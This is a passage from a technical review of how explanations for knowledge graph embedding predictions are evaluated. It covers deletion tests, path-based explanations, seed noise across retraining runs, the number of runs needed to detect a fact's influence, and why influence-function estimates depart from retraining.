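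When several facts support a prediction together, the smallest set whose removal damages the prediction is usually not the set whose removal damages it most. A prediction can therefore have several necessary explanations of different lengths, and the user has to decide how long an explanation can be.

The eXpath experiments include such a curve. This table shows the percentage drop in MRR for different limits on the number of facts removed:

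| Model and dataset | 1 fact | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 23 | 34 | 45 | 58 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 70 | 81 | 88 | 96 |
| Average of 12 combinations | 48 | 55 | 64 | 71 |

The gain from each extra fact shrinks quickly. On WN18RR, eight facts can be all the training facts about the subject and object. Sun and colleagues do not include a curve for randomly chosen facts, which would show how much of the damage comes from choosing the facts well.

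Lonardi and colleagues compared four methods on FB15k-237, including a version of Kelpie limited to one fact. They took 50 random test predictions that ComplEx ranked first. For each method, they removed all the facts it had chosen for those predictions and retrained the model.

| Method | Average number of facts | Average places lost | MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |
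| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, 1 fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| Kelpie, up to 4 facts | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |

Data Poisoning and full Kelpie are on the trade-off curve when effect is measured by average places lost. When it is measured by Hits@1, single-fact Kelpie replaces Data Poisoning on the curve, but the two differ by one prediction out of 50. Full Kelpie displaced three more predictions than single-fact Kelpie but removed almost four times as many facts. The clearest result is that removing the facts CRIAGE chose had little effect, displacing two predictions compared with 14 for full Kelpie.

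Even the longest explanations left 36 of the 50 predictions in first place. Rossi and colleagues had found a much larger effect for the same model and dataset, with full Kelpie lowering Hits@1 by 0.59 instead of 0.28. Different training settings may be one reason. Lonardi and colleagues chose new settings because the validation loss rose during training with the earlier ones. The new model was somewhat less accurate, with a test MRR of 0.31 against 0.37.

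### Why MRR can change the order of methods

The earlier example from Lonardi and colleagues, with two predictions that both start in second place, is part of a comparison of three methods:

| Method | New ranks | Total places lost | MRR | Predictions still in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 6 | 0.31 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |

MRR ranks method A first, then B, then C, but B pushes the most predictions out of the top two. MRR can also reverse the order given by total places lost. If A had moved its second prediction to fifth place instead of eighth, its predictions would have dropped three places in total and B's only two. But A's MRR of 0.35 would have put it behind B, because MRR gives more weight to places near the top.

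Average places lost has the opposite weakness, because a single large drop can dominate it. In the ComplEx experiment, CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer score almost the same on this measure, at 0.14 and 0.16. But CRIAGE displaced only two predictions, and its figures are consistent with one falling six places and the other falling one. The AnyBURL explainer displaced seven, nearly all by a single place.

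Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures along with explanation length, and using predictions that all start at the same rank. They also plot the change for each one, which shows that many of the 50 predictions did not change under any method.

### Explanations made of connected facts

The fact that Lisbon is in Portugal is evidence about Ana only if another fact connects her to Lisbon. A path, or chain of connected facts, shows this dependence. But the facts on a path are not necessarily the ones whose removal would stop the model from making the prediction.

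Suppose that two paths lead from Ana to Portugal, one through her birthplace, Lisbon, and one through her employer, a company with its headquarters in Portugal. Each path has two facts, and either path is enough for the model to make the prediction. A sufficient explanation needs both facts from one path, while a necessary explanation needs one fact from each path. A user who sees only the path through Lisbon might expect the prediction to fail without that path, but the one through Ana's employer would still support it.

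Methods that consider only facts about the subject can't return a whole path. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a path leads from Paris to Île-de-France, then to France, then to Europe. Kelpie's sufficient explanation for placing Paris in Europe could include only the first link, because the others don't mention Paris. Considering facts that don't mention the subject can also make an explanation shorter. If Ana was born, lives and works in Lisbon, three facts about her connect her to Portugal, but all three depend on the single fact that Lisbon is in Portugal.

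eXpath removes only facts attached to the subject or object, but it uses two kinds of rule to choose them. Some rules follow a path between the two entities, while others link two properties of one entity, such as a film's Japanese language and its Japanese origin. Leaving out the path rules reduced the average effect of single-fact explanations by 27%, compared with 4.5% for the property rules. But paths were not the important part everywhere. On FB15k-237, with up to four facts removed, the average drop in MRR was 35% with both kinds of rule, 33% without paths and 21% without properties.

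A model also may not depend on a rule that is reliable. For *Porco Rosso*, the AnyBURL explainer used the rule that anime films come from Japan, which is right 85% of the time, but removing the film's link to the anime genre had no effect on ConvE's prediction. eXpath chose the film's language, which appears in four rules with confidences of 67%, 31%, 19% and 12%. Sun and colleagues put their combined confidence above 90%, but their own formula gives at most 84%, about the same as the anime rule. Confidence alone therefore barely distinguishes the two facts, yet removing the language lowered the average reciprocal rank by 73%.

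KGEPrisma, the method in *From Latent to Lucid*, can select facts that mention neither the subject nor the object. It finds the 40 training facts with embeddings most similar to the prediction's and keeps those with the same relation. It then compares the patterns of links around these facts with the patterns around corrupted versions of them. A simple statistical model picks out the patterns that best separate the true facts from the corrupted ones, and KGEPrisma fills in these patterns with facts about the prediction.

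KGEPrisma found a chain of three facts in WN18RR to explain TransE's prediction that Treponemataceae is a kind of bacteria family. The order Spirochaetales includes Treponemataceae, the division Eubacteria includes Spirochaetales, and Eubacteria also includes the bacteria family. The fact linking Eubacteria to Spirochaetales contains neither Treponemataceae nor the bacteria family, so a search limited to neighbouring facts could not have selected it.

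The evaluation used 30 well-predicted facts for each model, removed every fact in their explanations and retrained the model, with ten runs in all. The table shows some of the average MRRs, where lower means more damage. KGEPrisma has three variants, and each column gives the result of the best one.

| Facts removed | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, WN18RR | DistMult, WN18RR | TransE, Kinship |
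|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Random nearby path | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Kelpie | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| KGEPrisma, best variant | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

KGEPrisma had the largest effect in three of these five cases. An MRR that rounds to 0.00 means that the predictions typically fell hundreds of places. The evaluation does not report how many facts each method removed, and one pattern can match many facts. KGEPrisma's explanation for DistMult's prediction that an actor's net worth is in US dollars contains six facts, namely his appearances in three films and the currency of each film's budget. The random baseline removed a single path of two facts for FB15k-237. Without these counts, we can't place KGEPrisma on the trade-off curve or tell how much of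 its advantage comes from removing more facts.

For TransE on FB15k-237, no method did noticeably better than random removal. Most of TransE's correct predictions linked an entity to itself, such as Kansas City being its own location, and a path to another entity can't support such a link.

### A benchmark of sensible explanations

*LinkLogic* compares explanations with common sense. Its benchmark covers 6,260 parent–child facts from Freebase. For the fact that Leopold Mozart was Maria Mozart's parent, the accepted clues include that Maria's brother Wolfgang was Leopold's child and that her mother Anna was Leopold's wife. The method adds random noise to the subject's and object's vectors 1,000 times. It then fits a regression that predicts changes in the target's score from changes in the scores of nearby paths.

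The regression favours a short list of paths, even when the evidence is redundant. When a child had more siblings, there was more possible evidence, but the number of paths in the regression's explanation stayed roughly constant. A simple ranking by path score returned more paths as the number of siblings grew. The shorter list is easier to read, but it can leave out backup facts that would preserve the prediction if other facts were removed.

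One experiment revealed such backups. When the method could use reverse facts, such as Leopold having a child called Maria, it ranked one first in 95% of cases. After the researchers removed this fact from the candidates, the top path for Maria went through her mother, followed by the fact about Wolfgang. They did not retrain the model without the reverse fact, so the result shows which other paths change with the prediction, but not whether they could have supported it alone.

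The benchmark can't measure influence either, and the paths may contain facts that are not in the graph. To explain the prediction of Anne Frank's mother, the method used a "spouse" link between Anne and her sister Margot. The graph had no relation for siblings, and the model had apparently substituted "spouse", which also holds in both directions. The link is useful for understanding the embeddings, but its influence can't be tested by removing it from the training data because it was never there.

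### What an explanation tells a user

Lonardi and colleagues warn that an influential fact need not be a cause in the world. They also ask whether an explanation answers a question that a user has. A chemist might want to know whether a predicted reaction would rank lower if the model had been trained without the fact that compound A reacts with compound C. A necessary explanation answers this directly, provided that retraining confirms it. Kelpie's sufficient explanations are harder to interpret because they show that a set of facts produces the same answer for other entities, not that the set would support the original prediction by itself.

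Some papers on paths make stronger claims. Sun and colleagues write that paths can represent causal relationships with the predicted link, and that strong support and confidence make their rules robust for causal reasoning. But confidence only measures how often a pattern holds in the graph. Most anime films come from Japan, for example, yet changing a film's genre would not change its country. *From Latent to Lucid* presents each explanation as a rule, as specific facts and as an analogy with a similar case, and says this should increase users' trust. It supports this by discussing examples, but does not test it on users. A convincing path could also make a wrong prediction more believable.

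A more practical risk is that redundant facts can mislead someone editing the graph. Suppose an editor learns that Ana's recorded birthplace is wrong and deletes it, expecting the nationality prediction to change. If the prediction stays the same because her residence also supports it, the editor may conclude that the model never used the birthplace. The editor could test this by retraining the model without either fact.

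## How much do retrained models differ when nothing relevant is removed?

Retraining a model without a fact usually changes both the training data and the random choices made during training. Those choices alone can alter a prediction. Differences that come only from them are called seed noise, after the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator.

Training is random in several ways. Every vector starts with random values. The program shuffles the facts before each epoch, so Ana's birthplace may come early in one run and late in another. Negative sampling picks false answers at random. Many models also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network or embedding at each step. Even with identical random seeds, training on different types of graphics processor can produce different models.

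### Same accuracy, different predictions

Méroué and colleagues varied each of these sources with five seeds while holding the others fixed, and then varied them all together. They trained seven models: TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, a graph neural network and a transformer. The main datasets were FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-S, a small graph from Wikidata.

Overall accuracy hardly changed between retrainings. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 averaged 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and most other combinations of model and dataset varied about as little. The largest exception was RotatE on WN18RR, which averaged 0.326 with a standard deviation of 0.039.

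The individual answers changed much more. To compare two runs, Méroué and colleagues take the first *K* answers that each run gives to a question and count how many they share. If *T*₁(*q*) and *T*₂(*q*) are the two sets of answers to question *q*, and *Q* is the set of all test questions, the prediction overlap is

$$\text{Pred-Overlap@}K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{|T_1(q)\cap T_2(q)|}{K}$$

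Suppose one run's top three answers for Ana's nationality are Portugal, Brazil and Spain, and another's are Portugal, Spain and Angola. The runs share two of three answers, so the overlap for this question is 0.67.

For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs gave the same top answer on about 60% of questions or fewer. Two RotatE runs shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, all five RotatE runs gave the same top ten for only 54 of 40,932 questions. TransE was more consistent: two runs gave the same top answer on 80% to 100% of questions and shared nearly eight of their top ten.

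A second measure, Space-Overlap@*K*, compares each entity's *K* nearest neighbours in the two sets of embeddings. It uses neighbours because coordinates aren't comparable between sets, since rotating a whole set of vectors changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. In two DistMult runs on FB15k-237, an entity kept only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours on average. Explanation methods that start from nearby entities, such as ExamplE, may therefore select different examples when the seed changes.

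Changing only one of the starting values, the order of facts, the negative samples or the dropout caused about as much disagreement between models as changing all four. So did running the same seeds on five types of graphics processor. The least accurate settings tended to be the least stable, but the most accurate were not consistently more stable than those in the middle.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues described the problem in 2024 as predictive multiplicity, in which models with nearly the same accuracy disagree about individual cases. According to Méroué and colleagues, Zhu's group checked whether different runs agreed on placing the correct answer in the top *K*, and found that voting across runs reduced the disagreement. This check ignores the other answers in the list, where much of the variation occurs.

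Méroué and colleagues tested voting on whole lists. They put the runs into groups of five and combined each group's answers, either by giving points for rank or by using the scores. Both methods made the top-ten lists more stable for every model, but groups still disagreed. Voting also means that an explanation has to account for the group's answer, so researchers would have to retrain all five models without a fact to find its influence.

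### How often does a correct answer stay first?

The overlap measures include questions that the models get wrong, whereas deletion tests use predictions that a model got right. A later study gives better evidence about those. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained 20 runs of each model and counted the questions that at least one run answered correctly. The table gives shares of all test questions:

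| Model | FB15k-237: average run | FB15k-237: at least one run | WN18RR: average run | WN18RR: at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DistMult | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| ConvE | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On FB15k-237, a question that at least one DistMult run got right was right in 69% of runs on average (0.25 divided by 0.36). On WN18RR the figure is 92%. Researchers who choose a question because one run got it right are more likely to pick one that most runs get right. Another run should therefore also get at least about two thirds of such questions right on FB15k-237 and nine tenths on WN18RR. Changing only the seed could still make the model get up to a third of these questions wrong on FB15k-237.

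This loss comes from how researchers choose the targets. Suppose a model always answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and answers each of the other 60 correctly in half of its runs. One run gets about 70 right, and researchers take those 70 as targets. After retraining with a new seed and the same data, the model still gets the 40 reliable ones right, but only about 15 of the other 30 targets. Hits@1 on the targets drops from 1.00 to 0.79. Accuracy on all 100 questions stays at about 70%, because the new run also gets about 15 questions right that the first run missed.

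The study also explains why WN18RR is steadier. Leaving aside models that rarely succeeded in all their runs, every run of every model put the right answer first on 47% of WN18RR questions, compared with 10% on FB15k-237. For 98% of these easy WN18RR questions, the training data contained the reverse fact. On FB15k-237, the right answer to an easy question typically appeared in 966 training facts as the object (or subject) of the same relation, compared with five for the questions that no run got right. A prediction with that much support is unlikely to depend on any one fact. Predictions that a single deletion could overturn are more likely to be close calls, which a new seed could also overturn.

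### The random-deletion baseline

A deletion test therefore needs a control that shows how far MRR falls when the deleted facts are unrelated to the targets. Bhardwaj and colleagues included one, in which they deleted random facts from anywhere in the graph and retrained. On FB15k-237, random deletions lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, while deleting the facts chosen by the influence function lowered it to 0.60, so about four fifths of the latter drop would have occurred anyway. One deletion per target removes only 0.04% of the training data, so the random deletions can have had little effect by themselves.

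The remaining difference of 0.08 is also uncertain. The targets kept first place in 53% of cases after random deletions and in 44% after deletions selected with the influence function. With 100 targets, a gap of five to seven percentage points could easily arise by chance.

The other models gave similar results on FB15k-237, with MRRs of 0.65 for ComplEx, 0.63 for ConvE and 0.75 for TransE after random deletions. On WN18RR, the four models' MRRs stayed between 0.93 and 0.99, so the large drops from targeted deletions on that dataset can't be seed noise.

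The changed ranking filter, which Betz and colleagues criticised in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.35 that ComplEx's MRR lost after random deletions on FB15k-237, so seed noise isn't the main cause of that drop either. The other 0.11 or so is a rough estimate of how much retraining lowers MRR when researchers choose targets that one model ranked first.

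The experiment had several sources of seed noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues removed one by training against all entities instead of sampled negatives, but they used dropout, which is another. They also used a shared cluster with three types of graphics processor, so they may have trained the original and retrained models on different hardware.

### Why a later comparison found smaller changes

Lonardi and colleagues also removed facts from FB15k-237 and retrained ComplEx. Removing the facts CRIAGE chose lowered MRR only to 0.973, far above the 0.65 that Bhardwaj and colleagues got from random deletions.

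The filter explains much of this gap. Lonardi and colleagues ignore any competing answer that appears in the training, validation or test data, so deleting a fact from training doesn't turn it into a wrong answer in the ranking. When Betz and colleagues restored a proper filter to the earlier test, deleting random neighbours left ComplEx at 0.87 instead of 0.65, which closes about two thirds of the gap.

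Part of the remaining difference may come from the types of questions used. Lonardi and colleagues rank only objects, as in (Ana, nationality, ?), while Bhardwaj and colleagues also rank subjects, as in (?, nationality, Portugal). A question about the subject can have hundreds of plausible answers, and in the 20-run study, FB15k-237 questions with many known answers were harder. The two groups also used different training settings and samples of targets.

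The seeds could matter too, but Lonardi and colleagues do not report them, and they include no random deletions or retraining run with nothing removed. In the CRIAGE run, 48 of the 50 predictions kept first place after retraining, which partly makes up for these missing controls. Unless that run was unusually lucky, seed noise was small in their experiment, and most of the 14 predictions that full Kelpie displaced probably lost first place because of the facts it removed.

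### One model or the average model?

Seed noise also makes the definition of influence ambiguous. Let *s* stand for the random choices in a training run. Researchers can keep them fixed and compare two runs, or average the difference over many values of *s*:

$$I_s(x,z)=\psi_{G,s}(z)-\psi_{G\setminus\{x\},s}(z), \qquad \bar I(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[I_s(x,z)\big]$$

Suppose Ana's birthplace has an influence of 1.5 on Portugal's score with one seed, −0.2 with another and 0.5 with a third. Its average influence is 0.6, although the fact slightly lowered the score in the second run.

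The two quantities have different uses. If a website lists Ana as Portuguese because of one trained model's prediction, explaining that prediction requires the influence for that model's seed. An editor who plans to delete her birthplace and train a new model needs the average influence over seeds, because the new run's random choices aren't known yet. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction for machine learning in general, calls the first kind single-model attribution, and argues that existing methods predict only how a new model would behave on average. Repeating an accurate single-model method over many seeds also gives the average, but the influence in one run can't be recovered from the average.

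Reusing the seed after deleting a fact doesn't always keep the random choices fixed. Shuffling 272,114 facts generally produces a completely different order from shuffling 272,115, and the negative samples may then also go to different facts. Giving the fact a weight of zero instead of deleting it avoids this problem.

Even with the same seed, two training runs may diverge. Méroué and colleagues trained models on different graphics processors with the same seeds and data, so the models' disagreements presumably began with tiny differences such as rounding. If those differences can grow until the top answers change, so can the small change from removing one fact. The influence measured with one seed is then real for that model, but much of it may be due to chance in that run.

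*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores for the same example also vary from seed to seed, so removing a highly ranked example may not change the next model predictably. The paper defines influence through a hypothesis test, measuring how well the distribution of gradient dot products for the full training set can be distinguished from the distribution after the example is removed.

### How many retraining runs are enough?

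Suppose that Portugal's probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing Ana's birthplace lowers it by 0.02 on average. If we train one model with the birthplace and one without it, the difference between their probabilities has a standard error of 0.05 × √2 = 0.07, more than three times the effect. If the noise is normally distributed, removing the birthplace will appear to raise the probability in 39% of such comparisons.

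Averaging reduces the noise. With *n* runs that include the fact and *n* that don't, a noise level of σ and a true effect of δ, the effect equals two standard errors when

$$\delta = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{8\times 0.05^2}{0.02^2} = 50$$

The test therefore needs about 50 runs with the fact and 50 without it. Even then, the measured difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. Raising the chance of exceeding two standard errors to 80% takes about 100 runs of each kind.

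The number of training runs needed to detect a fact's influence depends heavily on the size of the effect. An effect of 0.05 needs only eight runs with the fact and eight without it, and an effect of 0.5 is obvious from one of each. This is why one retraining run can reveal the influence of a reverse fact in WN18RR but not that of a typical fact in FB15k-237.

Searching for the most influential fact takes longer. The 50 runs with all the facts can be reused for every comparison, but each candidate fact needs another 50 runs without it. For the 75 neighbours of an average prediction in FB15k-237, that is 3,800 runs, or about 40 days at 15 minutes each, compared with 19 hours for one run per neighbour. Even if none of the 75 had any influence, on average three or four of the estimates would still differ from zero by two standard errors or more.

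Matching the seeds can reduce the number of runs needed if the paired runs stay similar, but it wouldn't reduce the number if their results were uncorrelated. In the example, five pairs would be enough with a correlation of 0.9.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Removing a fact can change which answer ranks first even if the average scores stay the same. Suppose Brazil always scores 3, and Portugal scores 4 in every run that includes Ana's birthplace. Without the birthplace, Portugal scores 2 in half of the runs and 6 in the other half. Its average is still 4, so the fact has no average influence, but Portugal now ranks below Brazil in half of the runs.

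Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as a change in the whole distribution of results over training runs. They give three versions:

| Version | What it measures | Birthplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | drop in the average after removal | 0 |
| Variance influence | increase in the variance after removal | 4 |
| Wasserstein influence | how far the results have to move to turn one distribution into the other | 2 |

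In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the largest mean influence and the largest Wasserstein influence belonged to different training points. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the results much more uncertain. They also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

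To avoid retraining for every example, they use unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through each training step. Let *r*ₜ be the estimated shift in the parameters at step *t* from leaving the example out, α the learning rate and *H*ₜ the average curvature of the current batch. Let *g*ₜ be the example's gradient divided by the batch size, or zero if the example isn't in the batch. Then

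$$r_{t+1} = (I-\alpha H_t)\,r_t + \alpha\, g_t$$

Gradient Rollback leaves out the factor *I* − α*H*ₜ. In the earlier example with facts A and B, including it gives the true change for A, −0.25, instead of −0.50.

Each ordinary training run also yields an estimate of the result the same run would have produced without the example, so 50 runs can provide results both with and without it. On a dataset of concrete strength, these estimates were closer than the original models' results to those of models retrained without the example, as measured by both means and Wasserstein distance.

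Applying the method to a knowledge graph would take a lot of memory, because each fact needs its own *r*, which is as large as the model. In a 200-dimensional DistMult model of FB15k-237, storing *r* would take about 0.9 gigabytes for one prediction's 75 neighbours and about 3.2 terabytes for all the training facts.

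## Why do influence estimates depart from retraining?

Seed noise limits how closely any estimate can match a single retraining run, but influence functions also depart from retraining for systematic reasons. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference into five parts. Three arise because the formula describes an unusual kind of retraining, which starts from the trained weights, stays near them and ignores any training left unfinished. The other two are calculation errors from treating the removal as a small change and solving the Hessian system inexactly.

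### The five parts

An influence function estimates how far the existing vectors would move if a fact were removed, so it resembles retraining that continues from those vectors. Leave-one-out retraining usually starts from random vectors and can end at different ones. Suppose Ana's vector has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and two facts about her have losses of ½(*x* + *y* − 2)² and ½(*x* − *y* − 1)². Training reaches (1.5, 0.5), where both losses are zero. If we remove the second fact and continue training, the vector stays there because the first fact still fits perfectly. If we restart from (0, 0), training ends at (1, 1). For a target with the score *x* − *y*, the removed fact therefore has an influence of 1 when we retrain from scratch and 0 when we continue. The influence function also gives 0, because the loss of a perfectly fitted fact has zero gradient. Bae and colleagues call this difference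 the warm-start gap. It can distort both the size of an estimate and the ranking of facts.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which shrinks estimates most where the curvature is low and can therefore change the ranking too. Suppose one fact pulls with a strength of 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 1, and another pulls with a strength of 0.004 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01:

| Damping λ | Movement from the first fact | Movement from the second fact |
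|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.036 |

The second fact ranks first until λ reaches about 0.03. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose λ to make the Hessian invertible, not to match retraining, so a different value might have changed the ranking of some of their facts.

The non-convergence gap appears when training stops early. In the one-parameter model with two facts and a ridge penalty of 1, the embedding should reach 2/3, but suppose training stops at 1/2. If we then remove one fact and train further, the embedding stays at 1/2 because that is the minimum for the remaining fact. The removed fact therefore seems to have no influence. But further training with both facts would have raised the embedding to 2/3, so removing the fact lowers the final embedding by 1/6.

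Comparing two continued runs, one with the fact and one without it, separates the effect of the fact from the effect of extra training. When Bae and colleagues tried this on four datasets, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining rose from 0.24 to 0.52 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and from −0.14 to 0.53 on handwritten digits. The improvement suggests that unfinished training disturbs the order of the effects as well as their sizes. Koh and Liang had expected it to add roughly the same amount for every example, which would distort only the sizes.

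Linearisation error comes from treating the complete removal of a fact as a tiny change. It mostly affects the sizes of the estimates, but it can reorder facts when some have much less support than others, as explained earlier. Solver error comes from methods such as LiSSA that stop before they have fully inverted the Hessian. Stopping LiSSA early acts like extra damping, so it can change both the sizes and the order.

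### Which parts were largest

To measure each part, Bae and colleagues ran a chain of retrainings. The first started from scratch, the second from the trained weights, and each later one added another of the formula's assumptions. The distance between the outputs of neighbouring models in the chain gives the size of one part. They repeated this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The rows below use different output scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

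| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LeNet, digits | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
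| Transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

For the neural networks, nearly all of the difference came from the first three parts. These proportions may not hold for knowledge graphs. Removing one of the thousands of images used to train the digit networks was a very small change, but removing one of four facts about an entity in WN18RR is a much larger change for that entity's vector. Linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data.

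Keeping the solver errors small also took a lot of computation: 5,000 to 10,000 LiSSA steps, usually repeated five times. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that neither LiSSA nor conjugate gradients gave usable estimates in a practical amount of time. Their test model had about 1.6 million parameters, roughly half as many as a 200-dimensional DistMult model of FB15k-237.

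### The proximal Bregman response function

Even if the formula doesn't describe ordinary retraining, it may accurately describe what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the model we would get by starting from the trained weights and raising the loss on one training example, while keeping the model's predictions and weights close to what they were.

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, *y*ᵢ the model's output for training example *i*, *y*ᵢˢ its output at θˢ, and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of that output. With the losses added up instead of averaged, the PBRF for removing fact *x* is

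$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_i D_i(y_i, y_i^s) \;-\; L(x,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

The Bregman divergence *D*ᵢ measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent to the loss at the old output, so it is zero when the output hasn't changed. For squared loss, it is half the squared change in output. Replacing the training loss with these divergences makes θˢ the best solution before the removal, even if training stopped early.

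In the one-parameter model, we can treat the ridge penalty as a third example with a target of 0. If training has reached 2/3 and λ is 0, the PBRF moves the embedding to 1/2, a change of −1/6, exactly as retraining does. If λ is 1, the PBRF changes the embedding by only −1/9, and the damped influence function estimates a change of −1/12. If training stops at 1/2 and λ is 0, the PBRF changes the embedding by −1/4, which is larger than the true effect of −1/6.

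For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under three kinds of retraining. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Network | From scratch | From trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
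| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals per network, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to tell from zero, so these results show no sign that the estimates predicted retraining from scratch. The estimates agree much better with the PBRF, and Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix as the exact influence for the PBRF. That is true of the PBRF's initial rate of change, but estimating the effect of removing a whole example still involves a linearisation error.

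Influence estimates also agree well with the PBRF partly because both use the same λ. Raising λ keeps both close to the trained weights, which reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the gap to ordinary retraining. An estimate can therefore match the PBRF better but predict the effect of retraining less accurately.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the PBRF as its target because large networks have no unique minimum and are seldom trained to convergence. A reader of *Influence functions*, a blog post explaining the paper, objected that anyone interpreting a model wants to know what leave-one-out retraining would do. The author replied that the PBRF, which is local, still gives useful information but misses data that mattered only earlier in training.

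The same could happen in a knowledge graph. Ana's birthplace might move her vector towards those of other Portuguese people early in training, and her other facts might then keep it there. The PBRF would then show little change, while retraining from scratch might produce a different vector. The PBRF is therefore the wrong quantity for an editor who plans to delete the fact and retrain, but it may be good enough for finding errors. In a set of digit images with 10% random labels, both the PBRF and influence functions helped to find the mislabelled images.

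### Are influence functions fragile?

The work on the PBRF was partly a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). That paper began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

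Influence estimates generally matched retraining less closely for larger networks. For the digit with the highest test loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining itself was unreliable. Training for two more epochs on the full data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

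The warm-start gap can't explain these low correlations, because Basu and colleagues continued training from the existing weights. They also report that retraining from scratch gave similar results, which seems to conflict with the large warm-start gaps in the later study. Bae and colleagues argue that earlier tests used strong regularisation or unusually long training, which both shrink the gaps. This could explain the conflict, but neither group tested the other's networks under the other's conditions.

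*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, but retrained only the network's last layer after each removal. With the other layers fixed, the problem is convex, much like CRIAGE's calculation for a single embedding, so the experiment is a weak test of whether depth makes influence estimates less accurate. The paper's correlations still fell sharply on larger networks.

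One study suggests that the problem may lie in how researchers check the estimates. When training continued on a digit network, its test loss jumped abruptly, a sign that it had left the original minimum. The study also shows two sets of estimates that each correlate at 0.85 with the retraining results, although only one follows the true changes closely. Estimates can therefore rank the changes correctly but get their sizes badly wrong.

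In the fragility study, the estimates for a small digit network with weight decay were fairly accurate for the 100 training images with the highest influence scores and much worse for images around the 30th percentile. This difference may be the study's most useful finding for explanations. The five-part study removed random images, most of which probably had little influence, so its near-zero correlations may understate how well the formula finds the few influential ones. This fits the deletion tests on WN18RR, where the influence function usually found a fact whose deletion damaged the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, however, says the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as one of the classical remedies.

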